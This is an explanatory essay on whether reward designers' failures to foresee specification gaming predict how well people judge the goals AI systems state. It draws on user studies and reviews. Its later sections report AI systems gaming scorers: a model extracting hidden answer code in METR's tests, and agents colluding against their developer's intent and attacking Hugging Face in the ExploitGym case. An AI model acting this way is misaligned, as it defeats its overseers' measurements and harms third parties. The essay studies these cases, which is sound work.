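# Whether evidence from reward design transfers to judging the goals an AI states

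## The two tasks and the argument from one to the other

Reinforcement learning is a way of building AI systems in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions and receives numbers in return. A rule called the reward function, usually a piece of code, assigns the numbers, and training makes behaviour with high totals more likely. People write reward functions, and quite often the trained agent does something they never wanted. More recent AI systems can also state their goals in plain words, and people must then decide whether those goals are safe to act on. Do the mistakes people make when writing reward functions tell us anything about how well people will judge the goals that AI systems state?

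### Writing a reward function

In reward design, a designer writes a reward function meant to capture something they want, picks a training algorithm, trains an agent and looks at the result. An optimizer is a process or agent that searches for ways to satisfy an objective, which here means the training algorithm and the agent it produces. The optimizer works on the reward function as written, so anything the designer had in mind but left out has no effect on it.

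The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way down the track.

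This is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The circling is a loophole because it satisfies the objective as written in a way the objective's author would reject. An earlier post by Krakovna, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, reserved the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. On this view, the learning algorithm worked correctly, and the fault is in the task description.

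Retellings of the boat case tend to omit that OpenAI's researchers didn't write the score, which came with the game. They looked at someone else's objective and decided it was good enough to use, which is closer to judging a stated goal than most reward design is.

Even a competent designer can miss something like the lagoon. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer thinks of particular scenarios and makes sure the reward leads to the right behaviour in those, but the agent then meets new ones. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes the mistake semi-formally. Let U be the objective as written and V what the designer really values. The designer runs through the options that come to mind, finds that option π₁ scores highest on U, and notes that π₁ is also good by V. The optimizer searches a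 larger set of options and finds some π₀ with U(π₀) > U(π₁) and V(π₀) far below V(π₁). For the boat, π₁ is finishing the race and π₀ is the lagoon. The designer may have correctly ranked every option they considered, but they didn't consider the lagoon.

### Reading a stated goal

A stated goal is an AI system's natural-language description of what it is trying to bring about. The evaluator is the person who must decide whether that goal is safe to act on. The worry is that the system is misaligned. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a misaligned system as one whose behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended.

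Researchers already use software to do a rough version of this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes the instructions for an automated grader that reads an assistant's stated goals and sorts them into aligned, benign and misaligned. Seeking power, deceiving people or maximising a score counts as misaligned, even if the assistant also states pleasant motives. Curiosity and aesthetic preferences count as benign. These instructions should catch a system that says it wants power, but a goal that sounds fine is harder to judge.

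At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral objective for an AI would be its gain in compression of sensory data over time. Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it, so a gain in compression is roughly the discovery of a pattern. Schmidhuber expected this objective to motivate science and art. During questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that such a system would instead build devices that encrypt very regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The system would gain enormously in compression each time, because the key turns apparent noise into an obvious pattern.

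No AI stated this goal, but it was expressed in words, and a listener who had only those words saw a flaw that its proposer had missed. If the same goal were described more plainly, as a love of finding patterns, the grader would probably pass it as curiosity. This is a single anecdote, and Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* lists it only among "alleged" historical cases. Still, it shows that someone can catch a flaw of this kind from wording alone, even when a person who has thought about the goal for much longer has missed it.

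### Why the system is honest by assumption

The argument assumes that the system is honest, meaning that it says what it believes and does not try to mislead. The system may still be mistaken, incomplete or misaligned. Assuming honesty isolates the question of whether people can see what a goal implies. If the system might lie, an evaluator who approves a dangerous goal may have believed a lie, and we would learn little about that question from the approval.

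*Truthful AI* (2021) defines honesty and two related terms in logical notation. A system is honest if, for every statement S, it states S only when it believes S. It is truthful if it states S only when S is true, and undeluded if it believes S only when S is true. An honest system can therefore say something false that it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes the same distinction, measuring honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. As *Truthful AI* acknowledges, the definition of honesty is weak, since a system that never says anything satisfies it. It also allows a system to mislead people by carefully selecting which truths to state, which is why the assumption here rules out trying to mislead as well.

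Honesty in this sense doesn't make a goal safe. In *How to solve deception and still fail* (2023), Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems might learn human values, imagines that researchers have solved deception and then select AI systems for plans that people approve of. He expects the resulting system to be open about a goal that, like King Midas's wish, sounds good but would turn out badly, and he expects people to approve it.

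Nobody can currently guarantee such a system, and it isn't obvious that anyone could check for one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that people would rate as true, which can look identical to reporting what it believes throughout training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, present systems in everyday use often oversell their work and fail to mention problems with it.

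So the honest system is a favourable case. Evaluators who miss dangerous goals even here should expect to do worse with systems that lie. Doing well with an honest system suggests they will do well with other systems only to the extent that those systems are also honest.

### The argument

1. People who write reward functions often miss flaws in their own objectives.
2. They have exact code, a known optimizer and the chance to run tests.
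3. The evaluator of a stated goal has none of these, and did not write the goal.
4. Both tasks draw on the same ability, that of working out what an objective will lead to.
5. So the evaluator will do at least as badly as the designers.

"Badly" here refers to the miss rate, the share of flawed objectives that a person accepts as sound. The argument has the form "if they couldn't do it with every advantage, you won't do it with none". Arguments of that form can be very good, but this one works only if the advantages are real and the evaluator has no other advantages that make up for lacking them.

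Premise 1 has decent support, at least in one field. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports near-universal flaws in the published reward functions it examines.

Premise 2 is ambiguous about tests. OpenAI found the lagoon by training the agent, and that training was the test. When a designer writes a flawed reward, runs it and then sees the flaw, the miss came before the test, so the test can't count as help that failed. Tests add weight to the argument only if designers looked at the results and still accepted a bad objective. The code and the choice of algorithm are different because a designer has both before training starts.

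Premise 3 is mostly right about what the evaluator lacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends assuming that nobody can inspect or list all the goals an AI trained with current techniques has learned. It presents this as a simplification that is true enough to work with, because the tools needed to read a model's internals don't exist yet and behavioural tests would be inadequate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) goes further and warns of goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and that may not show in what the system says. If that's right, a stated goal can be sincere and still leave out part of what drives the system. The evaluator may also not know how capable the system is. This matters because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, a very good optimizer can find a solution that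 a poorer one would never reach.

But "did not write the goal" seems to me the weakest part of the premise, because not having written the goal could help or hinder the evaluator. Authors know what they meant, which should help, but they are also attached to it. Arbital speculates that people who favour an objective start to think like someone persuading a boss, looking for reasons why the option they like also best serves the other party's goal. An evaluator with no stake in the goal would be less prone to this. The entry calls this psychologising and offers no measurements, so it is only a reason to doubt the premise.

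### Foresight and recognition

Premise 4 refers to one ability, but there are at least two. Foresight is seeing a bad consequence from the objective alone, before observing any behaviour. Recognition is seeing that a concrete behaviour or outcome is bad once somebody shows or describes it. OpenAI's researchers did not foresee what the boat would do, but they easily recognised that it was bad when they saw it. I doubt that anyone who has watched the burning boat go in circles needed an explanation of what was wrong.

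The published record of specification gaming is lopsided in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, and each one made the list because someone looked at what an agent had done and saw that it was wrong. Every example is therefore a problem that the designers failed to foresee but someone later recognized. The list can't include loopholes that nobody noticed, so it is poor evidence about how often recognition fails. Premise 4 therefore holds if the evaluator has only a sentence to go on and must rely on foresight. If the evaluator can judge concrete outcomes, the designers' record is little evidence against the evaluator's judgment. Krakovna and colleagues also note that people often find it easier to judge a result than to specify success in advance.

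Arbital's guesses about why people miss bad options fit the distinction. One guess is that someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite because people don't generate options they would hate. People may also skip options that are merely strange, or stop once they find a nice option that serves the goal, without asking whether another would serve it better. These are all failures of search, since everybody sees the problem with dynamite once it is mentioned.

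Arbital also claims that people resist when someone points out the bad option, more than they would if they had simply overlooked it. They resist the prediction that an optimizer would choose that option, but they don't defend a universe of encrypted ones and zeros as a good outcome. That prediction is harder for an evaluator to deny when the system itself states that it would choose the option.

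A pessimist can reach the same conclusion without citing reward designers' record. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI searches parts of the option space that people don't, and that people cannot inspect its output and determine whether the consequences will be good. He infers this inability directly from the gap in ability between people and the AI. But his argument concerns what people can work out from their own knowledge, and an honest AI can tell them things they don't know.

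### The reply

An evaluator can ask an AI what it plans to do, whereas the designer of a reward function has to think of a behaviour before checking how the function scores it. An honest and informed system can name behaviours the designer forgot. Suppose the CoastRunners agent had been able to talk, and a researcher had asked how it meant to get the highest score. If it had answered "By circling in the lagoon", the researcher would have known before the first race that the reward was flawed. The evaluator therefore has to recognise a bad plan when the system describes it, rather than foresee it.

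When an AI answers questions about its goals, being informed matters as much as being honest, because the questions are valuable where the AI has information its questioner lacks. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator sees all the data but can't interpret the laser readings, while the drone's AI may have good estimates of the size and distance of the objects around it. If an AI can't predict what it would do with more power or in an unfamiliar situation, its honest answer is of very little use.

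Steiner raises a different difficulty. People could fail to ask about an impact that they would immediately see as important if they considered it. The same failure of foresight would then occur in choosing the questions instead of in specifying the objective. A commenter on his essay replies that we should first ask which questions we would regret asking, by our current values, and what precautions we should take. *Truthful AI* describes a similar device, "truthfulness amplification", in which the listener follows a statement with questions such as whether a trusted third party would judge it misleading. An evaluator can ask open questions like these without having thought of the lagoon.

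They do require the system to know what people would mind. Another commenter argues that every statement leaves a listener with some wrong expectations, so a system can at most avoid misleading people in ways they consider important, and to do that it must understand human values. The commenter concludes that assuming honesty comes close to assuming alignment. That seems too strong, because a system can know what would horrify its questioner, want it anyway, and, if honest, say so when asked. But the objection does show that the reply needs more than sincerity. A system with a poor idea of what people care about could answer every question in good faith and never mention the one consequence that mattered. The evaluator would then have to foresee that consequence, and premise 4 applies in full to that task.

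## How often reward designers missed flaws in their own objectives

The usual evidence that reward designers miss flaws in their own objectives is a collection of cases, such as the 60 or so that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, which stacking would raise. The arm instead raised that face by flipping the block over. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

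The list doesn't support the premise that designers "often" miss such flaws. Krakovna merged several existing collections of failures and asked readers to send in more, but nobody counted the projects in which the reward function did what its author wanted. The sixty cases could come from a hundred projects or from a hundred thousand. The list does prove that professional researchers sometimes miss flaws, even on quite simple tasks. Measuring the rate would require choosing a group of designers before knowing how they will do, then counting how many miss a flaw.

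### Thirty designers and a small task

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* with 30 people from four American research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, five were research master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

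The task used a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, where an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. On each of its 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for a single step. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a 10 percent chance on each step. Participants had plain instructions to teach the agent to eat as much as possible. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and returns to the food.

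Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or watered. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They had about an hour to train at least three agents. During training they saw graphs of how much the agent ate and how much reward it collected, plus a map of where it spent its time. They could watch the agent afterwards. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best configuration. Booth and colleagues promised an extra ten dollars to anyone whose configuration produced one of the ten best-performing agents.

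Participants could have written a correct reward function by giving 1 for every step on which the agent was fed and 0 for every other step, and every available algorithm could learn from that. But 97 percent of them used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for things that should help the agent reach its goal, such as not being thirsty. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

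Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards without relying on the agents that participants had trained. For a given layout of food and water, they calculated the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) under the participant's reward. They then compared how much an agent following that policy would eat with how much it would eat under the simple correct reward. If the amounts matched, the reward was valid for that layout. This check separates a bad objective from bad training because it shows what a very good optimizer would do with the four numbers.

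| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 (first 12 participants) | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 (other 18 participants) | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| All | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The other 53 percent submitted a reward that, in at least some layouts, favours something other than eating as much as possible. Booth and colleagues shrank the grid after the first 12 participants because they saw people struggling. The smaller grid seems to have helped with the opposite-corner layouts, though the groups are too small to be sure.

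Participants' spoken comments as they worked suggest why this happened. Most (83 percent) said something that amounted to ranking the four states by how good it is to be in them. One participant, P25, gave fed and watered the maximum of 1 and hungry and thirsty the minimum of -1, then placed the other two in between on the grounds that being watered is better than being fed. But an agent maximises its total reward over the whole run, so it may never leave a fairly good state for a better one if it can stay there without penalty. Under P25's numbers, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Only about 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit each state.

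### One participant's reward worked through

Participant P23 submitted these four numbers:

| | Thirsty | Watered |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | -0.05 | 0.5 |
| Fed | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues examined a reward function with no obvious flaw for an agent that needs food and water. The agent gets the highest reward when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, a small penalty when it is both, and 0.5 when it is only one of them. They found that this reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are as far apart as possible, the policy that earns the most reward leaves the agent hungry but not thirsty.

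A short calculation shows why. It is a simplification made for this text, whereas Booth and colleagues computed the best policy in the full game. Suppose that thirst returns exactly 10 steps after a drink, that the food is d steps from the water, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. One feeding cycle then has these parts:

- The agent walks to the food, hungry but watered, and earns 0.5 on each of d steps.
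- It eats until thirst returns and earns 1.0 on each of 10 - d steps.
- It walks back to the water, hungry and thirsty, and loses 0.05 on each of d steps.

The total is 0.5d + (10 - d) - 0.05d, or 10 - 0.55d, and the cycle takes 10 + d steps. So the average reward per step is

(10 - 0.55d) / (10 + d).

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. On the 4 × 4 grid, the food is d steps away, where d ranges from 3 in the easiest layouts to 9 in the hardest. At d = 3, the feeding cycle earns 8.35 / 13, or about 0.64 per step, so feeding earns more than staying at the water. At d = 9, it earns 5.05 / 19, or about 0.27 per step, so the agent does better by never eating. This agrees with what Booth and colleagues found.

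In this version, staying at the water becomes the better policy once the food is five steps away. In the real game, thirst instead begins at random, with a 10 percent chance per step. If the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty under that rule, the averages are about 0.67 and 0.41. The crossover moves to about six steps, but the near and far cases stay on the same sides of 0.5.

Whether the reward works depends on the distance to the food, which the four numbers don't include. Someone could read the reward carefully, agree with every ranking in it, and still miss the problem. To see it, they would have to combine the numbers with the size of the grid, how quickly thirst returns and the fact that the agent maximises total reward.

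P23 understood in general terms how this kind of reward fails, but still submitted an example of it. At some point in the session, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but watered was "not the way to go". P23 explained that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty would make it worse, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". This is what P23's own submission does in the far layouts. Perhaps the remark came too late to act on, or P23 thought that 0.5 was small enough to be safe, which it is when the food is near.

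### What the 53 percent measures

Of the objectives that designers submitted, 53 percent were flawed. Their miss rate is the share of flawed objectives that they accepted, which can be different. Suppose a designer writes four rewards, three of them flawed, catches two of the flaws and submits the third flawed reward. The designer has missed one flaw in three, but 100 percent of the submissions are flawed. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and about half of the participants named an error in their setup at least once before changing a reward. P5, for example, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would deter the agent from walking back to the water. The submissions don't show how many flaws participants caught in this way.

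Participants could also submit a reward without judging it sound. The session ended after an hour, and everyone had to submit the best reward they had. The bonus went to participants whose agents ate a lot, and a reward that failed in some layouts could still win it.

The tests that participants ran were also weaker than they sound. The program drew a new layout at random each time somebody trained an agent. Food and water were in two different corners, which makes twelve possible layouts, and in four of them the corners were opposite. If all twelve were equally likely, a single run had a one in three chance of getting an opposite-corner layout, and three runs would all avoid those layouts about 30 percent of the time. Some participants probably watched their agent eat in an easy layout and never saw it in a hard one. They knew that the layout varied, so they could have worked out what would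 happen in the other layouts, but only by predicting it without seeing it.

One result suggests that people passed over better rewards they had already tried. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and whose final choice was valid in the easy layouts. They used three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), an abandoned reward did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. With one algorithm, participant P20's abandoned reward scored 138,092 on the true measure, while the reward P20 submitted scored 1,031. But participants had not always used these algorithms and settings, so a better reward may not have looked better at the time. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues found that a reward's success depends heavily on the algorithm that learns from it.

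Participants had one hour in one toy world, and most were students. Professionals with months to spend would presumably do better at Hungry Thirsty. But the task was also very easy. The reward had four numbers, the instructions gave the true goal, and a correct answer was simpler than what nearly everyone wrote. Booth and colleagues note that in many real problems the true measure of success is itself hard to write down, and that their method would not work there. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, so the 53 percent shouldn't be used to estimate how often working engineers fail.

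Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners about the reward function they had designed most recently, which is closer to ordinary work. Seven of them (29 percent) had seen their trained agent exploit a loophole they had not foreseen, and had then changed the reward to remove it. The practitioners were not selected for having made such mistakes. The figure leaves out loopholes that nobody noticed, and it relies on people's memory of their own mistakes. Fifteen of the 24 had started from somebody else's reward function, so even designers often begin by judging another person's objective.

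Measuring the miss rate directly would require showing people a mix of flawed and sound objectives and recording which ones they accept. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study with part of this set-up. In it, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions to satisfy another person's preferences, and many of the functions came from the collection that Booth and colleagues had published. However, the study was designed to test whether a new metric helps people choose, not to count the flaws they accept.

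More recent work suggests practice hasn't changed much. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned rewards for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a small craft on a pad. Ten chose rewards that score the craft throughout its descent instead of only at the end, and their weights for things like tilting and crashing varied widely. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts and lists familiar flaws it causes. But it cites Booth's and Knox's groups for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

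### Rewards in published driving research

The review by Knox and colleagues provides a second count, this one covering working researchers. It examines 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one the reviewers found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. The reviewers included published papers regardless of how good their reward functions were. They tried to work out the full reward function for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers, and got enough information for their calculations on nine.

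The main test compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher score. This happens when the points for covering half the route outweigh the penalty for crashing.

For a finer test, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of crashing each reward would tolerate. Let G be the total reward for a drive. There is some probability p of arriving safely at which the reward is indifferent between staying parked and setting out:

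G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 - p) × G(crash).

In an invented example, staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 100 and crashing scores -10. This reward passes the first test because crashing scores less than staying parked. But p, the chance of arriving at which setting out and staying parked score equally, is only 10/110, or about one in eleven. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision and compared it with rough accident figures for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old does.

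These flaws remained after testing. All eight research groups that described how they arrived at their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes like the circling boat, and they suggest that trial and error would have caught any. A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked is harder to catch, because an agent that learns to drive without crashing scores higher than it would by doing either, and the designer sees only a car that drives. The flaw would matter if the car met conditions it couldn't handle, where it should stay parked but would score higher by setting out.

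The researchers may have known about some of these flaws. A designer may keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because an agent that crashes constantly at first could learn from a heavy penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They also point out that one of the nine papers presents its task as a racing video game, which shouldn't be held to road safety standards. Some of the seven failures may be shortcuts that researchers took knowingly in a simulator. But none of the eight shaped rewards in the papers they studied closely came with a description separating the true objective from the hints added to help learning, so a reader who wanted to use one would have had trouble telling which parts were the objective.

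### Choosing the right tests

If flaws survive because designers test in the wrong situations, better tests should expose them. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, tested this idea with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. Each reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, distance from other cars and distance from the target lane. After ten minutes to get used to the features, the experts completed four rounds of design, each with a new traffic scene.

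He and Dragan compared three ways of picking the next scene. The first picked at random, and the second picked the hardest-looking scene, the one with the most vehicles and cones close to the car. The third used an algorithm that treats the expert's reward as evidence of what the expert wants. The algorithm keeps many guesses about the true objective and gives more weight to those under which the expert's reward would have worked well in the scenes so far. It then proposes the scene that should narrow the guesses most.

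The researchers scored the results with seven checks they wrote for bad driving, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards that experts designed using the algorithm's scenes led to the fewest failed checks in new traffic. The scenes that looked hardest were often less useful because they repeated the same dense traffic, which the experts' earlier rewards already handled. The algorithm found failures in scenes that looked easy. In one case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

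A designer choosing tests by hand would probably pick crowded scenes. That is reasonable, but those are the scenes where the designer already expects trouble, so the tests depend on the same foresight as the reward. The experts had little difficulty judging the driving their rewards produced when they watched it. They gave poor ratings to some drives that had passed all seven checks, including ones where the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

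He and Dragan don't report what share of the experts' rewards were flawed, so their study gives no rate to compare with the others. The study is also small, and its car and traffic were much simpler than real ones. But it adds an explanation of how a competent person can test a reward several times and still keep a bad one.

### Scorers and AI systems in 2026

Current AI systems also work towards scores that people have written, as when an evaluator sets programming tasks and a program marks the answers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The result is a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half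 the time.

METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

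| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. When it left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks, which implies that it had flagged every attempt at them. People who measure AI systems professionally produced these tasks, and some of their scorers still had gaps that a capable model could find. In some cases the instructions ruled out what the model did but the automatic scorer failed to enforce them, so a gap in a scorer doesn't show that the task writers misstated what they wanted. METR adds that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

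A more serious case followed in July. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness didn't allow a break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The investigators concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

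In an impossible task, every way of getting a passing score is a loophole. The developers' mistake was about the software, so nobody could have found it by reading the scoring rule. Wijk and colleagues note that it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness allows a break-in. The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

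Both cases share the limitation of Krakovna's list, because they came to light when somebody noticed bad behaviour. METR reports the cheating it detected and warns that a future model which appears to misbehave less may only have learned to avoid detection. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The two reports show that people still write scorers with serious flaws in 2026, but they don't give the proportion of scorers that have them.

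### Foresight and flaws that survived testing

The Lego arm, the loopholes that seven of the 24 surveyed practitioners reported and the cheating that METR detected are all cases where designers failed to foresee a flaw in their objective. They are good evidence for premise 1, but in each case, as with the boat, a test or a review exposed the flaw.

The driving rewards are the best evidence of flaws that survived testing, because researchers trained agents on them, were satisfied and published. Some of those researchers may have known about the low crash penalties and not minded, though. Booth and colleagues' result is mixed evidence, because the 16 flawed rewards survived at least some training runs, but an unknown number were never tested on a layout that would have exposed the flaw. The experts in He and Dragan's study also worked with traffic scenes that didn't expose the flaws, which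 appeared when an algorithm chose better scenes.

So these studies support the claim that designers fail when their tests leave out the situation that matters, but not the stronger claim that they fail however well they test.

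## Precise code compared with a sentence about a goal

The researchers who designed the driving rewards wrote them down exactly, so they could have checked with simple addition whether crashing halfway through a drive scores more than staying parked. An evaluator who hears an AI system describe its goal in a sentence can't do this calculation. Under premise 3 of the argument, this is a disadvantage, but its size depends on how much exact code helps the people who have it.

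### Literal and interpreted objectives

Code defines what counts as success, so anyone who also knows the environment can compute which behaviour scores highest. That is how Booth and colleagues found the layouts where P23's reward fails. Software can help people who find a notation hard to read. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples satisfying a logical formula, so that whoever wrote the formula can compare it with what they meant. The researchers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

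But a computer applies code literally. The reward for the Lego arm didn't mention the blue block, so the arm had no reason to put anything on it. A person who heard "put the red block on the blue one" wouldn't flip the red block over, because they know what stacking is. A sentence can rule out loopholes its speaker never thought of, if the listener shares enough background. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), makes a similar contrast between clear rules, which are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", and judgment, which can adapt to new ones. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) goes further and claims that two parties can't reliably come to share objectives without natural language.

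These are advantages of giving instructions to a listener who understands them. When an AI states its own goal, the listener is the evaluator. The evaluator's knowledge of stacking affects only what the evaluator believes the system's goal is, and doesn't close any loophole in the system's actual goal.

An imprecise sentence can make a system's goal seem better than it is, because listeners fill in what the sentence leaves out. *Alignment Games* (2026) describes language as lossy compression, in which words point to concepts that speaker and listener share and the listener has to infer the rest. A person who says "I want the kitchen spotless by six" doesn't need to add that the food should stay in the fridge, because listeners assume it. A system whose only goal was a spotless kitchen could honestly say the same sentence. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation,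 Amplification, and Detection* (2026) counts it as a misunderstanding when a listener arrives at a different meaning from the one the speaker intended. Here the listener would have inferred a better goal than the system has, and might not discover the mistake until the system had thrown out the food.

### Whether people can read an exact rule

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can tell what an exact rule allows. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Researchers who work on autonomous systems often say that people can easily interpret such rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that said so, and none had tried the rules on anyone but its own authors.

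The 62 participants were a mix of people with and without a background in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. In each trial they saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag, played on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which never moved. Participants also saw a rule that restricted blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

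- The rule is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

This is a test of validation, which means deciding whether everything a specification permits is acceptable to the person it serves. An invented example shows why this is tricky. Suppose blue starts at home, and the rule requires blue to be at the flag at some time in the first 20 steps and at home at some time in the same 20 steps. Blue could satisfy the rule by walking to the flag and staying there, because it was already at home when the game began, though most readers will picture blue going out and coming back. The rule is invalid because it permits a plan that doesn't win.

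Each participant judged 30 rules. Some appeared as raw formulas, some as decision trees and some as English text, with one condition per line and indentation to show which conditions belonged together. Participants earned a flat five dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorers got another 25 dollars.

Participants answered 45 percent correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the rules were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. The scoring was a little harsh, because a participant who recognized that a rule was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

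More often than not, participants judged valid rules correctly and wrongly approved rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to approve a rule whether or not it is sound. They suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Arbital made a similar guess, without any measurements, about people who propose objectives for AI.

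Participants preferred the English text to the formulas and the trees, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. A study of this size could have missed a small benefit from English. The length of the rules made no detectable difference either, though all of them were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols.

People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and as confident when wrong as when right. This is a small group, and Siu and colleagues point out that such experts seldom check rules by hand. The researchers think practice in breaking rules, which auditors get, may help more with this task than practice in writing them.

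Applying the 45 percent figure to goals that AI systems state would be a mistake. Participants read English translated from logic, which differs from how people speak. If a person says "get the flag and come home", the listener understands that coming home comes after getting the flag. The translated rule doesn't imply that order, so a participant who read it as ordinary English could go wrong for that reason alone. Participants also knew exactly what counted as winning, whereas someone evaluating an AI's goal has to work out what would count as losing. Finally, participants could only read the rule, while those in a follow-up study could try out trajectories.

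The affirmation bias is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't seem to depend on the notation. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found it with another formal language. They also reanalysed data from students and researchers who judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. Those participants did better overall, but they too had more trouble when the right answer was no.

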